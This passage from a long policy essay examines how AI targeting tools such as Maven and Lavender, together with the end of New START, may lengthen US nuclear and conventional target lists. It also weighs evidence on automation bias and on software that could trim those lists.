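By early 2026 every US combatant command had licenses for Maven, including STRATCOM, which writes the nuclear war plan. A license doesn't show that STRATCOM uses the software on nuclear targets, and its commanders mostly describe other work when they talk about AI in public. STRATCOM is adopting AI while officials and analysts in Washington are again arguing, after three decades of cuts to the arsenal, over whether the United States needs more nuclear weapons.

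### What STRATCOM says it does with AI

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI* (2026) gives the most specific account of current use. It is an interview with STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, and General Randall Reed of US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment. Both commands use AI to plan routes and manage aircraft and other assets faster. Reed's command also uses it to predict when weather or rough seas will slow a movement. Reed said AI lets his staff give Correll options "faster and sooner", so Correll can develop his own options faster.

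The options Reed described are ways of moving forces, not lists of targets. But bombers need tankers and bases, and nuclear planning was so slow in the 1970s partly because planners had to work out each flight under each attack option. Faster logistics software could therefore let planners prepare more attack options, even if it never selects a target.

The bigger plans concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, help the president decide what to do and carry orders to the forces. Many date from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is modernizing them. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to that work. Cotton wanted AI to process data, share information quickly with allies and support decisions. Exchange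 Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reported that Correll said at a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers. These statements indicate the Pentagon's plans, but they don't establish which nuclear systems already use AI.

Saltini and colleagues describe what the finished systems might do. In early warning, AI could combine satellite and radar data to tell real warheads from decoys. In decision support, it could recommend responses within moments. In what they call adaptive targeting, it could keep updating and re-ranking targets as intelligence arrived, and generate new strike options to match. They expect targeting to be secondary to the other two uses. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, also expects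 AI to arrive first in warning sensors and decision-support tools.

Much of this is inference, as Saltini and colleagues acknowledge, because many details of NC3 are secret. For example, they think a new navy data link will probably include AI, although its manufacturer doesn't mention any. They also take tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models at the nuclear weapons laboratories as a sign that integration has begun. But those laboratories don't write the war plan, and the companies described the work as research on nuclear risks and on securing weapons and materials.

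Their evidence for AI in targeting is weaker still. It rests partly on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of NC3. STRATCOM was already pursuing something similar with ordinary software in 1994, when it adopted the "living SIOP". Planners may well be using machine learning on the target list today, but no public evidence shows it.

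### What the promises of human control cover

Correll told DefenseScoop that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used with nuclear weapons and would keep "a human-in-the-loop for decision-making". Cotton had said that human judgment would remain the final authority on nuclear use. In its 2022 review, the United States formally committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable commitment by then.

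These promises address the real danger that a machine could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm. Even people who want more AI in the nuclear forces usually accept them. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a war might escalate, but argues that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

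The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine treats planning and decision-making as two of the five separate functions of nuclear command and control. Planners choose targets months or years before any crisis. If software had nominated half the targets in an attack option and a president then ordered that attack, a human would have made the decision, and the United States would have kept its promise.

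The word "informing" in the 2022 text plausibly also covers the people who judge whether a warning is genuine or who recommend an option to the president during a crisis. It is unclear whether it covers an analyst approving a target in peacetime, and the text sets no minimum for how carefully the analyst must review the target. Human control of the launch has never kept target lists short, and the Cold War lists grew while presidents had that control.

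Even less is known about other countries. Russia, like the United States, has a vast command system with many old parts, according to Saltini and colleagues. China's command system is simpler and has less Cold War hardware, so China may be able to adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralized systems under committees led by their prime ministers. These descriptions don't show whether any of the four countries uses AI to choose nuclear targets.

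### The end of New START

The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but in September 2025 it offered to keep to the limits for another year. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The offer did not include verification, and American officials thought Russia might already have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, objected to replacing it with another two-country deal. He said a treaty with "only one nuclear power" was inappropriate when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported.

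President Trump wants a treaty that includes China. He raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi in May 2026 and called Xi's response very positive, according to WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*. In Shenzhen that November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

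The United States could therefore deploy more warheads without building any. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the country has about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. The military keeps most of the other 1,930 or so in storage, available to load onto missiles and aircraft. The deployed total is above the New START limit partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

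The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the air force has 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each and says it is ready to add more if directed. Putting three warheads on every missile, the number many Minuteman IIIs carried in the 1970s, would add 800 deployed warheads, although some missiles would first need new hardware. *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, also from The War Zone, reports that the navy's Trident missiles often carry fewer warheads than they could and that the navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine to comply with New START.

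Russia can add warheads too. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States ignored its offer. Adding warheads to existing missiles doesn't create new silos, so it wouldn't lengthen the American target list by itself. But it would let Russia threaten more American weapons, which could lead the United States to want more of them.

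### The case for a larger force

China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly. In *The Three-Body Problem*, Edelman (2026), a former head of policy at the Pentagon, writes that experts estimated it at roughly 200 warheads only a few years ago and that it now has about 600. Edelman cites Pentagon reports suggesting it will have nearly 1,000 by 2030 and probably 1,500 by 2035.

China has also built about 300 new silos for long-range missiles. In 2001 the American target base included only 300 to 400 installations in China, so the silos alone could nearly double that number. They are too far apart for one weapon to destroy several, so each is a separate aimpoint, and planners who can't tell which silos hold missiles may want to hit them all. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of success, as in the earlier worked example, the United States would need 300 weapons for the silos if it set a 70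 percent damage criterion, 600 if it set 90 percent and 900 if it set 95 percent.

Advocates of a larger force also worry about fighting Russia and China at once. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, argues that the United States must now judge its forces against simultaneous demands. Suppose a war with Russia would take 1,000 weapons and a war with China 500. A country that expects to fight only one of them needs 1,000, because the same weapons can cover either, but one that must be ready for both needs 1,500, even if neither opponent has added a missile. Edelman also asks how many weapons the United States would have to hold back after retaliating against one power to deter the other.

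The government has adopted much of this reasoning. The Biden administration's review called a near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states "an extreme circumstance". According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, told Congress in March 2026 that the force must be "robust enough to deter both peers simultaneously", even during a major conventional war with one of them. Before he took command of STRATCOM, Correll told the Senate in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that he agreed with a 2023 congressional commission's call to change the strategic force to account for two nuclear peers. He didn't say how many weapons that would take.

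*Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (Amato, 2026) proposes a deployed force of about 2,400 warheads in the near term. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (Kroenig and Rosenstein, 2025) also calls for more deployed warheads than the existing force has, along with new shorter-range weapons for regional wars.

| What is counted | Warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|
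| New START limit for each side | 1,550 deployed | Arms Control Association |
| US force, February 2026 | about 1,770 deployed, 3,700 in all | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Proposed US force | about 2,400 deployed | Amato |
| China today | about 600 in all | Edelman |
| China in 2030 | nearly 1,000 in all | Edelman |
| China in 2035 | likely 1,500 in all | Edelman |

Franklin Miller is probably the most striking supporter of the case for a larger arsenal, because he led the 1989–91 review that found so much excess in the war plan. Miller said in 2021 that officials had judged 1,550 weapons sufficient when Russia did not seem threatening and "China was not even in the discussion". He found it almost inconceivable that the same number could still be adequate. He gave no target count, but his experience with the review means he can recognise an inflated requirement better than most people.

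### The case against counting targets

Since Burke's day, critics have objected that this method calculates how many weapons would destroy what the enemy has, when the purpose of the force is to convince the enemy not to attack. Kadlec himself told Congress that the arsenal's role against China was "not to fight and win a nuclear war" but to deter China from using nuclear weapons or threatening to. That deterrence depends much more on whether Chinese leaders expect to lose things they value than on whether the United States can hit every silo. McNamara found in 1964 that doubling a force of 400 weapons would add little to the destruction. If something similar holds for Russia and China today, 1,770 weapons could threaten both.

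The silos matter most for damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them against the United States. Under that aim, the number of weapons the United States needs depends directly on the number of Chinese missiles. But damage limitation works only if the United States strikes first or China holds some missiles back. In a full retaliation, many U.S. weapons would hit the empty silos Burke complained about. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants to de-emphasize damage limitation, though not necessarily drop it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). He told a conference in August that since both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate" (Arms Control Association, 2026).

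People who have worked on the war plan reply that outsiders treat targeting as simple arithmetic. *A New Touchstone for Discussing U.S. Nuclear Policy* (Woolf, 2023) reviews a book in which several of them describe how many considerations go into assigning weapons. They also point out that the United States has never planned purely for retaliation against cities. Even the Obama administration's review, which found that the deployed force could be cut by a third, kept the focus on military targets. Threatening cities instead would take fewer weapons, but it would mean planning to kill civilians deliberately.

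A force also has to survive an attack before it can retaliate. If China's 1,500 warheads could destroy a large part of the American force on the ground, the United States might need more weapons, or a larger share of them at sea, even if it targeted nothing new. This is a better argument for weapons that are hard to destroy than for extra warheads on Minuteman missiles, whose silos are in known locations.

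Part of the case for expansion concerns allies more than the American homeland. Speaking at the same event as Miller in 2021, Edelman said that China's recent weapons tests threatened American guarantees to allies more than they threatened basic deterrence between the great powers. If so, the United States might need different weapons in Asia and Europe without needing many more long-range ones.

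### Is this requirement inflation?

One sign of requirement inflation is a list that grows while the objective stays the same. Adding China's new silos to a list of Chinese missile sites isn't inflation, though, because the silos are real. Planning to fight two opponents instead of one may be a bad choice, but it isn't inflation either, because civilian officials, not the planning staff, are openly changing the objective. Planners could still inflate requirements by combining a 95 percent damage criterion with cautious estimates of reliability and then adding a reserve for the second opponent, but only someone with access to the plan could find out whether they had.

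Another sign would be demand that follows the supply of weapons. Amato's proposal would take about 630 more deployed warheads, which is well within what the United States has in storage. That is a little suspicious, but a near-term proposal has to rely on existing weapons. The timing also counts against the idea that supply is driving demand, since Miller and the congressional commission made their case years before the treaty limits lapsed. STRATCOM's position gives more cause for concern. Correll told the Senate that the command creates the plans, submits documents describing the capabilities nuclear forces need, and is "uniquely positioned" to provide analysis for a review of nuclear policy. STRATCOM had the same combination of roles when it set out its preferred force in 1992.

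The strongest sign that a target list is inflated is that it shrinks when outsiders examine it. The Pentagon's 2026 nuclear strategy review, which Colby leads with Correll's help, includes another look at the guidance for STRATCOM's planning, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But its public emphasis is on giving the president additional limited options. When Schlesinger sought such options in 1974, planners added them to the large attacks and removed nothing. If Colby also reduces the role of damage limitation, the requirement may fall, but that would be because the objective had changed. To find inflation, reviewers would have to keep the objective fixed and go through the weapons and targets one by one, as Miller's team did.

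They would also need some independence. The officials in Woolf's account say past reviews succeeded because the civilians and officers knew and trusted each other. She adds that experts with less conventional views were less welcome, which limited the alternatives considered. Insiders may be good at noticing that planners have aimed too many warheads at one site, but less inclined to ask whether it needs to be a target at all.

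The public doesn't know how many aimpoints are in the current plan, what damage criteria apply to them, or how many weapons STRATCOM would hold back from a war with Russia to deter China. The Heritage Foundation's *A Nuclear Posture Review for the Next Administration*, which argues for a larger arsenal, concedes that calculating specific numbers would require classified intelligence and targeting figures. Edelman thinks it may take as long as a decade to settle what changes the American force needs, but the air force could start adding warheads much sooner.

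## Would AI tools speed up the growth of target lists?

No armed force has published the length of its target list before and after it adopted AI. Outsiders also find it hard to tell what part AI played in any particular attack, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out. The case that AI will lengthen target lists therefore rests on an argument with five premises:

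1. Software finds targets so cheaply that analysts' time no longer limits the list.
2. Somebody has to decide how confident the software must be before a target goes on the list. A small change in that threshold can add thousands of targets, much as a stricter damage criterion added thousands of weapons.
3. People cannot vet targets as fast as software can nominate them.
4. Commanders come to judge a targeting staff by how many targets it produces.
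5. Whoever runs the software gains authority over the list.

If all five claims are true, lists could grow faster than they did in the Cold War, and fewer people would be able to shorten them. The evidence is fairly good for the claims about the threshold and the limits on vetting. The claims about output and authority are mostly inferred from the nuclear record.

### Cheaper searching

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, allows armed forces to attack enemy fighters and military objects but does not require them to attack every one. Shereshevsky (2026), who teaches law at the University of Haifa, argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that armies have often held back, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everything the law allowed. As an illustration, a staff working by hand might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while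 an AI system might produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

The case that AI tools would speed up the growth of target lists is weaker for nuclear lists. The planners of SIOP-62, and later those at STRATCOM, already knew of far more targets than they wanted, so faster searching would add few silos, airfields or factories. It could add many more mobile missile launchers, whose locations quickly go out of date, and individual people, whom analysts used to investigate one at a time.

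A longer list leads to more attacks only if the force has the weapons to carry them out. According to FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), the limit in a war between major powers is "the ability to keep striking and keep defending" after the first salvos. The war with Iran supports this. CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* reports that the American stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles fell from about 3,000 to about 2,000. The manufacturer has been making no more than 200 a year, and at that rate replacing those 1,000 or so missiles would take at least five years. A shortage of defensive interceptors reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack, and finding more targets would not have changed that.

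But only some weapons ran short. The United States still had large stocks of ordinary bombs, and a source told The Jerusalem Post that the government had used up long-range army missiles to avoid riskier attacks by piloted aircraft. American forces still hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare cites.

A shortage of munitions also limits the number of attacks without limiting the length of the list. In the Cold War, planners could cite targets they lacked the weapons to cover as a reason to buy more weapons. No public evidence shows that anyone has used AI-generated targets this way, and CFR attributes the Pentagon's push for faster missile production to depleted stocks. Treaties have a similar effect. New START limited deployed strategic warheads until February 2026, however long the American target list became, so this objection is weaker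 for nuclear forces now than it was a year ago.

### Choosing the threshold

With a system like Lavender, somebody has to choose the score at which a person goes on the target list. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are combatants. A strict setting flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 990 other people, while a looser setting flags 950 combatants and wrongly flags 4,950 others.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
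|---|---|---|
| Combatants listed | 900 | 950 |
| Other people listed | 990 | 4,950 |
| Total names | 1,890 | 5,900 |
| Share of names that are correct | 48% | 16% |
| Combatants missed | 100 | 50 |

Even on the strict list, slightly more than half of the people are noncombatants, because noncombatants outnumber combatants 99 to 1 and a 1 percent error rate among them produces 990 mistakes. Loosening the setting adds 50 combatants and 3,960 noncombatants, about 79 for each additional combatant. A commander who looks only at how many combatants the system misses will see that number fall by half and may well prefer the loose setting.

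The damage criterion had a similar effect on the number of weapons. In the earlier worked example, raising the required probability of damage from 90 to 99 percent took about 24 weapons for each additional target damaged. In both cases the last few percentage points add the most weapons or names, and the person asking for them may never see how many. But nuclear planners needed more weapons when they made their standard stricter, while a targeting staff adds names by accepting weaker evidence.

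Different error rates are also easy to confuse. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* gives Lavender a 10 percent "false positive rate". Strictly, this would mean that the system flagged one in ten noncombatants, or 9,900 people in the example. But the Israeli officers had described a list on which about one name in ten was wrong. To produce such a list in the example while still finding 900 combatants, a system could wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of noncombatants.

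Lowering the score required to target someone lengthens the target list, and there is some evidence that commanders do lower it. Israeli officers described attacking people with lower scores when targets ran short. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a Washington Post investigation in *What is Human in Judgment?* and think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. But they too conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

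Better software could shorten the list instead. If it cut false alarms in the example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and still found 90 percent of the combatants, the strict list would shrink from 1,890 names to 999 and contain far fewer mistakes. This assumes that the army kept the same threshold and the same definition of a target.

However, an error rate measured in one place may not hold in another. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training data. For example, a model trained to recognize flooded buildings in Houston may do worse in Germany or Russia. If the false alarm rate rose from 1 to 5 percent when an army moved to a new area, the list of 1,890 names would grow to 5,850 even if no one changed the setting.

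### Time to check each target

A headquarters with 25 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, would have 200 reviewer-hours a day. Each day, they could spend two hours on each of 100 targets or six minutes on each of 2,000. At two hours per target, the strict list in the example would take them 19 days and the loose one 59. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to judge an AI recommendation and no way to audit it fully. At ninety seconds per target, the same 25 people could review 8,000 targets a day.

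This assumes the staff stays the same size, which the army decides. Spending two hours on each of 2,000 targets would take 500 reviewers. If Maven saves as much labor as the XVIII Airborne Corps's comparison suggests, an army could get about that many by moving a quarter of the staff this frees into vetting.

Software could also take over the routine part of the checking. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which people leave technical details to the system and spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack is legal. In 2020, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argued that AI would increase the need for human judgment, because military problems are ambiguous and reliable data are scarce.

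If software could safely approve 1,800 of the 2,000 targets, the reviewers would have an hour for each of the other 200, but somebody would have to know that those 1,800 were safe to approve. The official database still listed the school at Minab as part of a military base, so a program that approved every target matching the database would have approved the school as a target.

The time American reviewers spent on each target in Iran isn't public. The best evidence of hurried vetting is still the Israeli officers' account, which their army disputes.

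### Do reviewers defer to the software?

A skeptical reviewer may need only six minutes to make a check that someone who approves whatever the software recommends would not make in two hours. Experiments have found both excessive reliance on machine advice, called automation bias, and unwarranted rejection of it, called algorithm aversion.

The most realistic experiments found aversion to relying on software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared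 when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. More detail may well lead to better decisions, but it would also remove some of the reluctance that had kept approvals down. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed the AI to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice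 was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 and 18 percent for trials in which it was wrong.

Both groups failed to switch after correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the aversion, because the number of trials they counted is almost the same as the number of AI trials in all the easier rounds. Many of these participants had probably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. A more useful finding is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests resembled the conditions in which the army uses the system.

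Civilians deferred much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants playing drone operators saw eight images, each for about two thirds of a second, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the images, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 percent of the time in the second (423 people). Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. In an older experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, 35 percent of participants picked the terrorist suspect that an AI had named, while essentially nobody in the comparison group picked that person.

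Other officers in training largely ignored the AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed video clips to 54 Australian trainee officers, who had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be armed. Neither correct nor incorrect AI labels had a significant effect. The researchers then blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, expecting them to rely more on the labels, and again found no significant effect. Participants often shot a person who was holding an unusually shaped camera, so accurate labels could have prevented many errors. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

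The results probably differ partly because some participants could check the advice. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, and the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image they saw briefly, and those who were less confident deferred to the advice more. A reviewer who sees a score that software compiled from thousands of intelligence records may be in a position more like that of Holbrook's participants than that of the cadets, even though the cadets have the more relevant training.

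For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers trusted AI more when a person kept some control and when there was international oversight. But attitudes in a survey are weaker evidence than decisions, and none of these experiments had reviewers handle hundreds of recommendations a day for weeks. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army could instruct its staff, through its procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Staff would then approve bad targets even if none of them was personally biased toward machines.

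### Judging a staff by its output

Governments often publish target counts. The White House count for Iran that Klare cites includes subtotals, such as 1,450 industrial sites and over 2,000 command-and-control sites. These counts don't show whether the strikes achieved anything, or whether commanders rewarded the staffs that produced the most targets. The only direct evidence of pressure to produce targets is the Israeli officer's account of superiors who kept demanding more.

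Developers may add to the pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that developers largely judge AI agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. That paper covers AI agents in general, but CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* applies a similar concern to war, arguing that people have less chance to deliberate when success becomes associated with the speed and scale of targeting.

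Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that armed forces confuse efficiency with effectiveness. They note that industrial-scale targeting in Afghanistan did little to stop the insurgents from eventually retaking the country. They also borrow the military historian Martin van Creveld's example of the Pentagon adopting computers to manage a large amount of information, which then produced much more information to manage. This is a plausible account of how a targeting system could create its own work, but it does not measure how often that happens.

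The pattern of strikes in Somalia and Gaza suggests that commanders and war aims may matter much more than any measure of output. A government that wants a small war can choose not to strike most of the targets on a long list.

But a staff can't work out how many targets are enough from an aim like "destroy Hamas" or the Cold War's "prevail". Output is most likely to become the goal when the aim is this vague, because a commander then has little to measure progress by except the number of targets found and struck.

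### Who runs the software

SAC's computers were one of several reasons it won control of the nuclear target list in 1960. Today the people who configure targeting software could gain influence without being formally given control of the list. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes how AI can determine which options reach a commander. If software narrows a thousand targets to ten, the people who wrote its selection rules have limited the commander's options, even if the commander chooses freely among the ten.

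Information that doesn't fit the software may also lose influence. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde give the example of the Human Terrain Teams, which the United States sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge for commanders. They argue that the military largely set aside this knowledge, which was hard to quantify, in favor of remote surveillance and targeting. They see targeting partly as a way for institutions to exercise control, though other explanations of this history are possible.

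Control of Maven is less concentrated than control of SAC's computers was, because every combatant command has licenses. The supplier's power is also limited, because the Pentagon could replace it, though not quickly or easily. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, whose model Claude was used in Maven, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over. But RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the separation from Anthropic as complex, because it involved people and knowledge as well as software.

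Allies may find it hard to apply their own targeting standards if a coalition partner supplies the software and sets its threshold. According to the article in The Cove, an Australian commander answers to Australian law, whatever standard the partner uses. The worry is reasonable, but there is no public example of a command or a country gaining authority over a target list because it ran the AI.

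### Nuclear lists and strike lists

Nuclear planners have much more time than the staff of an air campaign. The same 25 reviewers, working 250 days a year, would have 50,000 hours. They could spend 20 hours on each of the 2,500 installations in the 2001 target base, or about three hours on each of the 16,000 in the 1985 one. Slow vetting is therefore unlikely to make a nuclear list of fixed sites grow. Cold War planners had months for each plan and still produced the excesses that Cheney's reviewers found, because nobody with authority had questioned their work.

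A nuclear list also lacks some of the checks that a conventional war provides. In an air campaign, a destroyed target can come off the list, and damage reports may reveal mistakes. According to Klare, Maven can use those reports to produce a new list within minutes. The list may then fill up again, but it at least reflects some evidence from outside the headquarters. Nobody carries out a nuclear plan, so a bad entry can stay in it for decades unless a person removes it.

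The difference in time would shrink if planners began continuously retargeting nuclear weapons against mobile launchers. The 25 reviewers would have 12 minutes for each target if they had to review 1,000 mobile targets a day, the number one research program envisioned in the 1990s.

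## Could the same tools check the growth?

Software that nominates targets could also search a list for targets to remove. But militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, according to Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of the methods that could shorten a list are older than AI, but AI would reduce the work they require.

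### Tracing targets and finding duplicates

Planners could link every target to the sentence of guidance that justifies it, and record who last confirmed the link and when. A language model could draft these links from the guidance and the target files, and an analyst would confirm or reject each one. A reviewer could then list every target without a link, or see how many weapons depended on a single sentence. An official who wanted to reword the guidance could see, without asking the planning staff, which targets the change would remove.

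Tracing would have been useful for SIOP-62. National policy allowed attacks on China only "as necessary", and a link to that sentence would have put the condition next to every Chinese target. But tracing does little when the guidance is loose. Almost any factory fits under "war-supporting industry", and a language model can write a plausible justification for a weak target as easily as for a strong one. Planners would reveal more if they had to state what the country would fail to achieve if it left the target alone. The general who briefed Cheney on the 725 weapons for Soviet transport couldn't answer a question like that.

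Software can also find a site that appears twice under different names, by comparing coordinates, images and descriptions. Overlaps between two commands' plans are harder to find, because few people may have access to both. GAO could not check for overlap with NATO's nuclear plan in 1991 because it did not have the plans, and software would not have helped. If each plan assigns two weapons to the same air base, removing the overlap saves two of the four. However, one command may have meant its weapons as a backup, so somebody has to ask that command before removing them.

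### Hitting one link instead of four

Analysts use nodal analysis to remove targets that each seem reasonable but are unnecessary as a group. They draw a system as a network of sites and the supplies that pass between them. They calculate how much output it would lose without each site, then look for the smallest set of sites whose loss would stop the system.

Suppose a mine sends ore to a processing mill, the mill supplies a steelworks, and the steelworks supplies a tank factory. Assigning two weapons to each site takes eight weapons. But other mines and mills could provide the ore, and a tractor plant could assemble the tanks, while only this steelworks can make armor plate. Two weapons on the steelworks would then be enough to stop tank production, and the other six would add nothing. For more certainty, a planner could add a third and still save five. The example simplifies the chain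 of tank targets that Franklin Miller's team found in the war plan. Kaplan gives no weapon numbers for that chain.

The saving depends on how much armor plate the factory has in stock. If it has three months' supply and builds 30 tanks a month, it will build another 90 tanks after the steelworks is destroyed. In a war that lasts a few weeks, destroying the steelworks, the mine or the mill would make no difference to the fighting.

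The example also assumes that nothing can replace the steelworks. If a second steelworks could make the plate, planners would need four weapons, and if four steelworks could, they would need eight and save nothing. An enemy has good reason to hide its stocks and spare capacity, so planners could misjudge which site matters. Hitting all four sites used more weapons, but it gave some protection against that mistake.

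AI could help most with collecting the information. Language models could search trade records, company reports and intelligence files for suppliers and stocks, which analysts would otherwise have to piece together by hand. But the same search might find fifty small suppliers that nobody had thought of targeting. If planners add the critical ones and keep all the existing targets, nodal analysis makes the list longer.

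### What the last thousand weapons add

Planners can also rerun a plan with lower damage criteria and compare the results. They could do this separately for different groups of targets, since even the first SIOP set individual minimums. These ranged from 80 to 97 percent for the groups Kaplan lists.

The table below uses the earlier example of 1,000 aimpoints to show what each additional thousand weapons would damage, with and without the risk of a shared failure.

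| Weapons | Additional targets damaged if failures are independent | Additional targets damaged with a 10% risk of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Second 1,000 | 210 | 156 |
| Third 1,000 | 63 | 35 |
| Fourth 1,000 | 19 | 8 |

Among the fourth thousand weapons, it takes about 53 to damage each additional target, or about 130 after accounting for the risk of shared failure. An official who saw these figures might decide that 2,000 weapons were enough.

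A spreadsheet can do this calculation, but it can't show whether a smaller plan would work. The SIOP-62 planners warned that removing some strikes would endanger bombers flying to other targets. Faster planning software could work out the routes, timing and refueling for a complete plan at each damage criterion, so officials could compare plans that the forces could carry out.

People without access to the plan can make only a rough version of the comparison. In 1991 SAC condensed more than 40 years of nuclear planning into rules of thumb for how many weapons it took to defeat a given number of installations. Censors removed the details, but according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Phoenix Study*, the remaining text gives an idea of how targets and damage levels determined the number of warheads. The text doesn't identify the targets for which a lower damage criterion would be enough.

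A rerun could also include effects that planners left out. If counting fire damage meant that 400 of the 1,000 aimpoints needed one weapon each instead of two, the plan would take 1,600 weapons instead of 2,000. The same model would predict more civilian deaths, which could be a reason to drop some targets.

Conventional planners could do something similar. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict suggests using AI to model more accurately how a weapon would damage critical civilian infrastructure, based on local building materials and terrain. If the model showed that destroying a power station would also cut power to a hospital, a commander might take the station off the list.

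### Flagging civilians and outdated records

Software that looks for signs of civilians already exists. Palantir demonstrated two such tools at a technology fair in Washington in 2025. Its Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the No Strike List, the military's worldwide list of certain civilian sites. The user decides what other data to use, how far from the target to search and how many checks to require.

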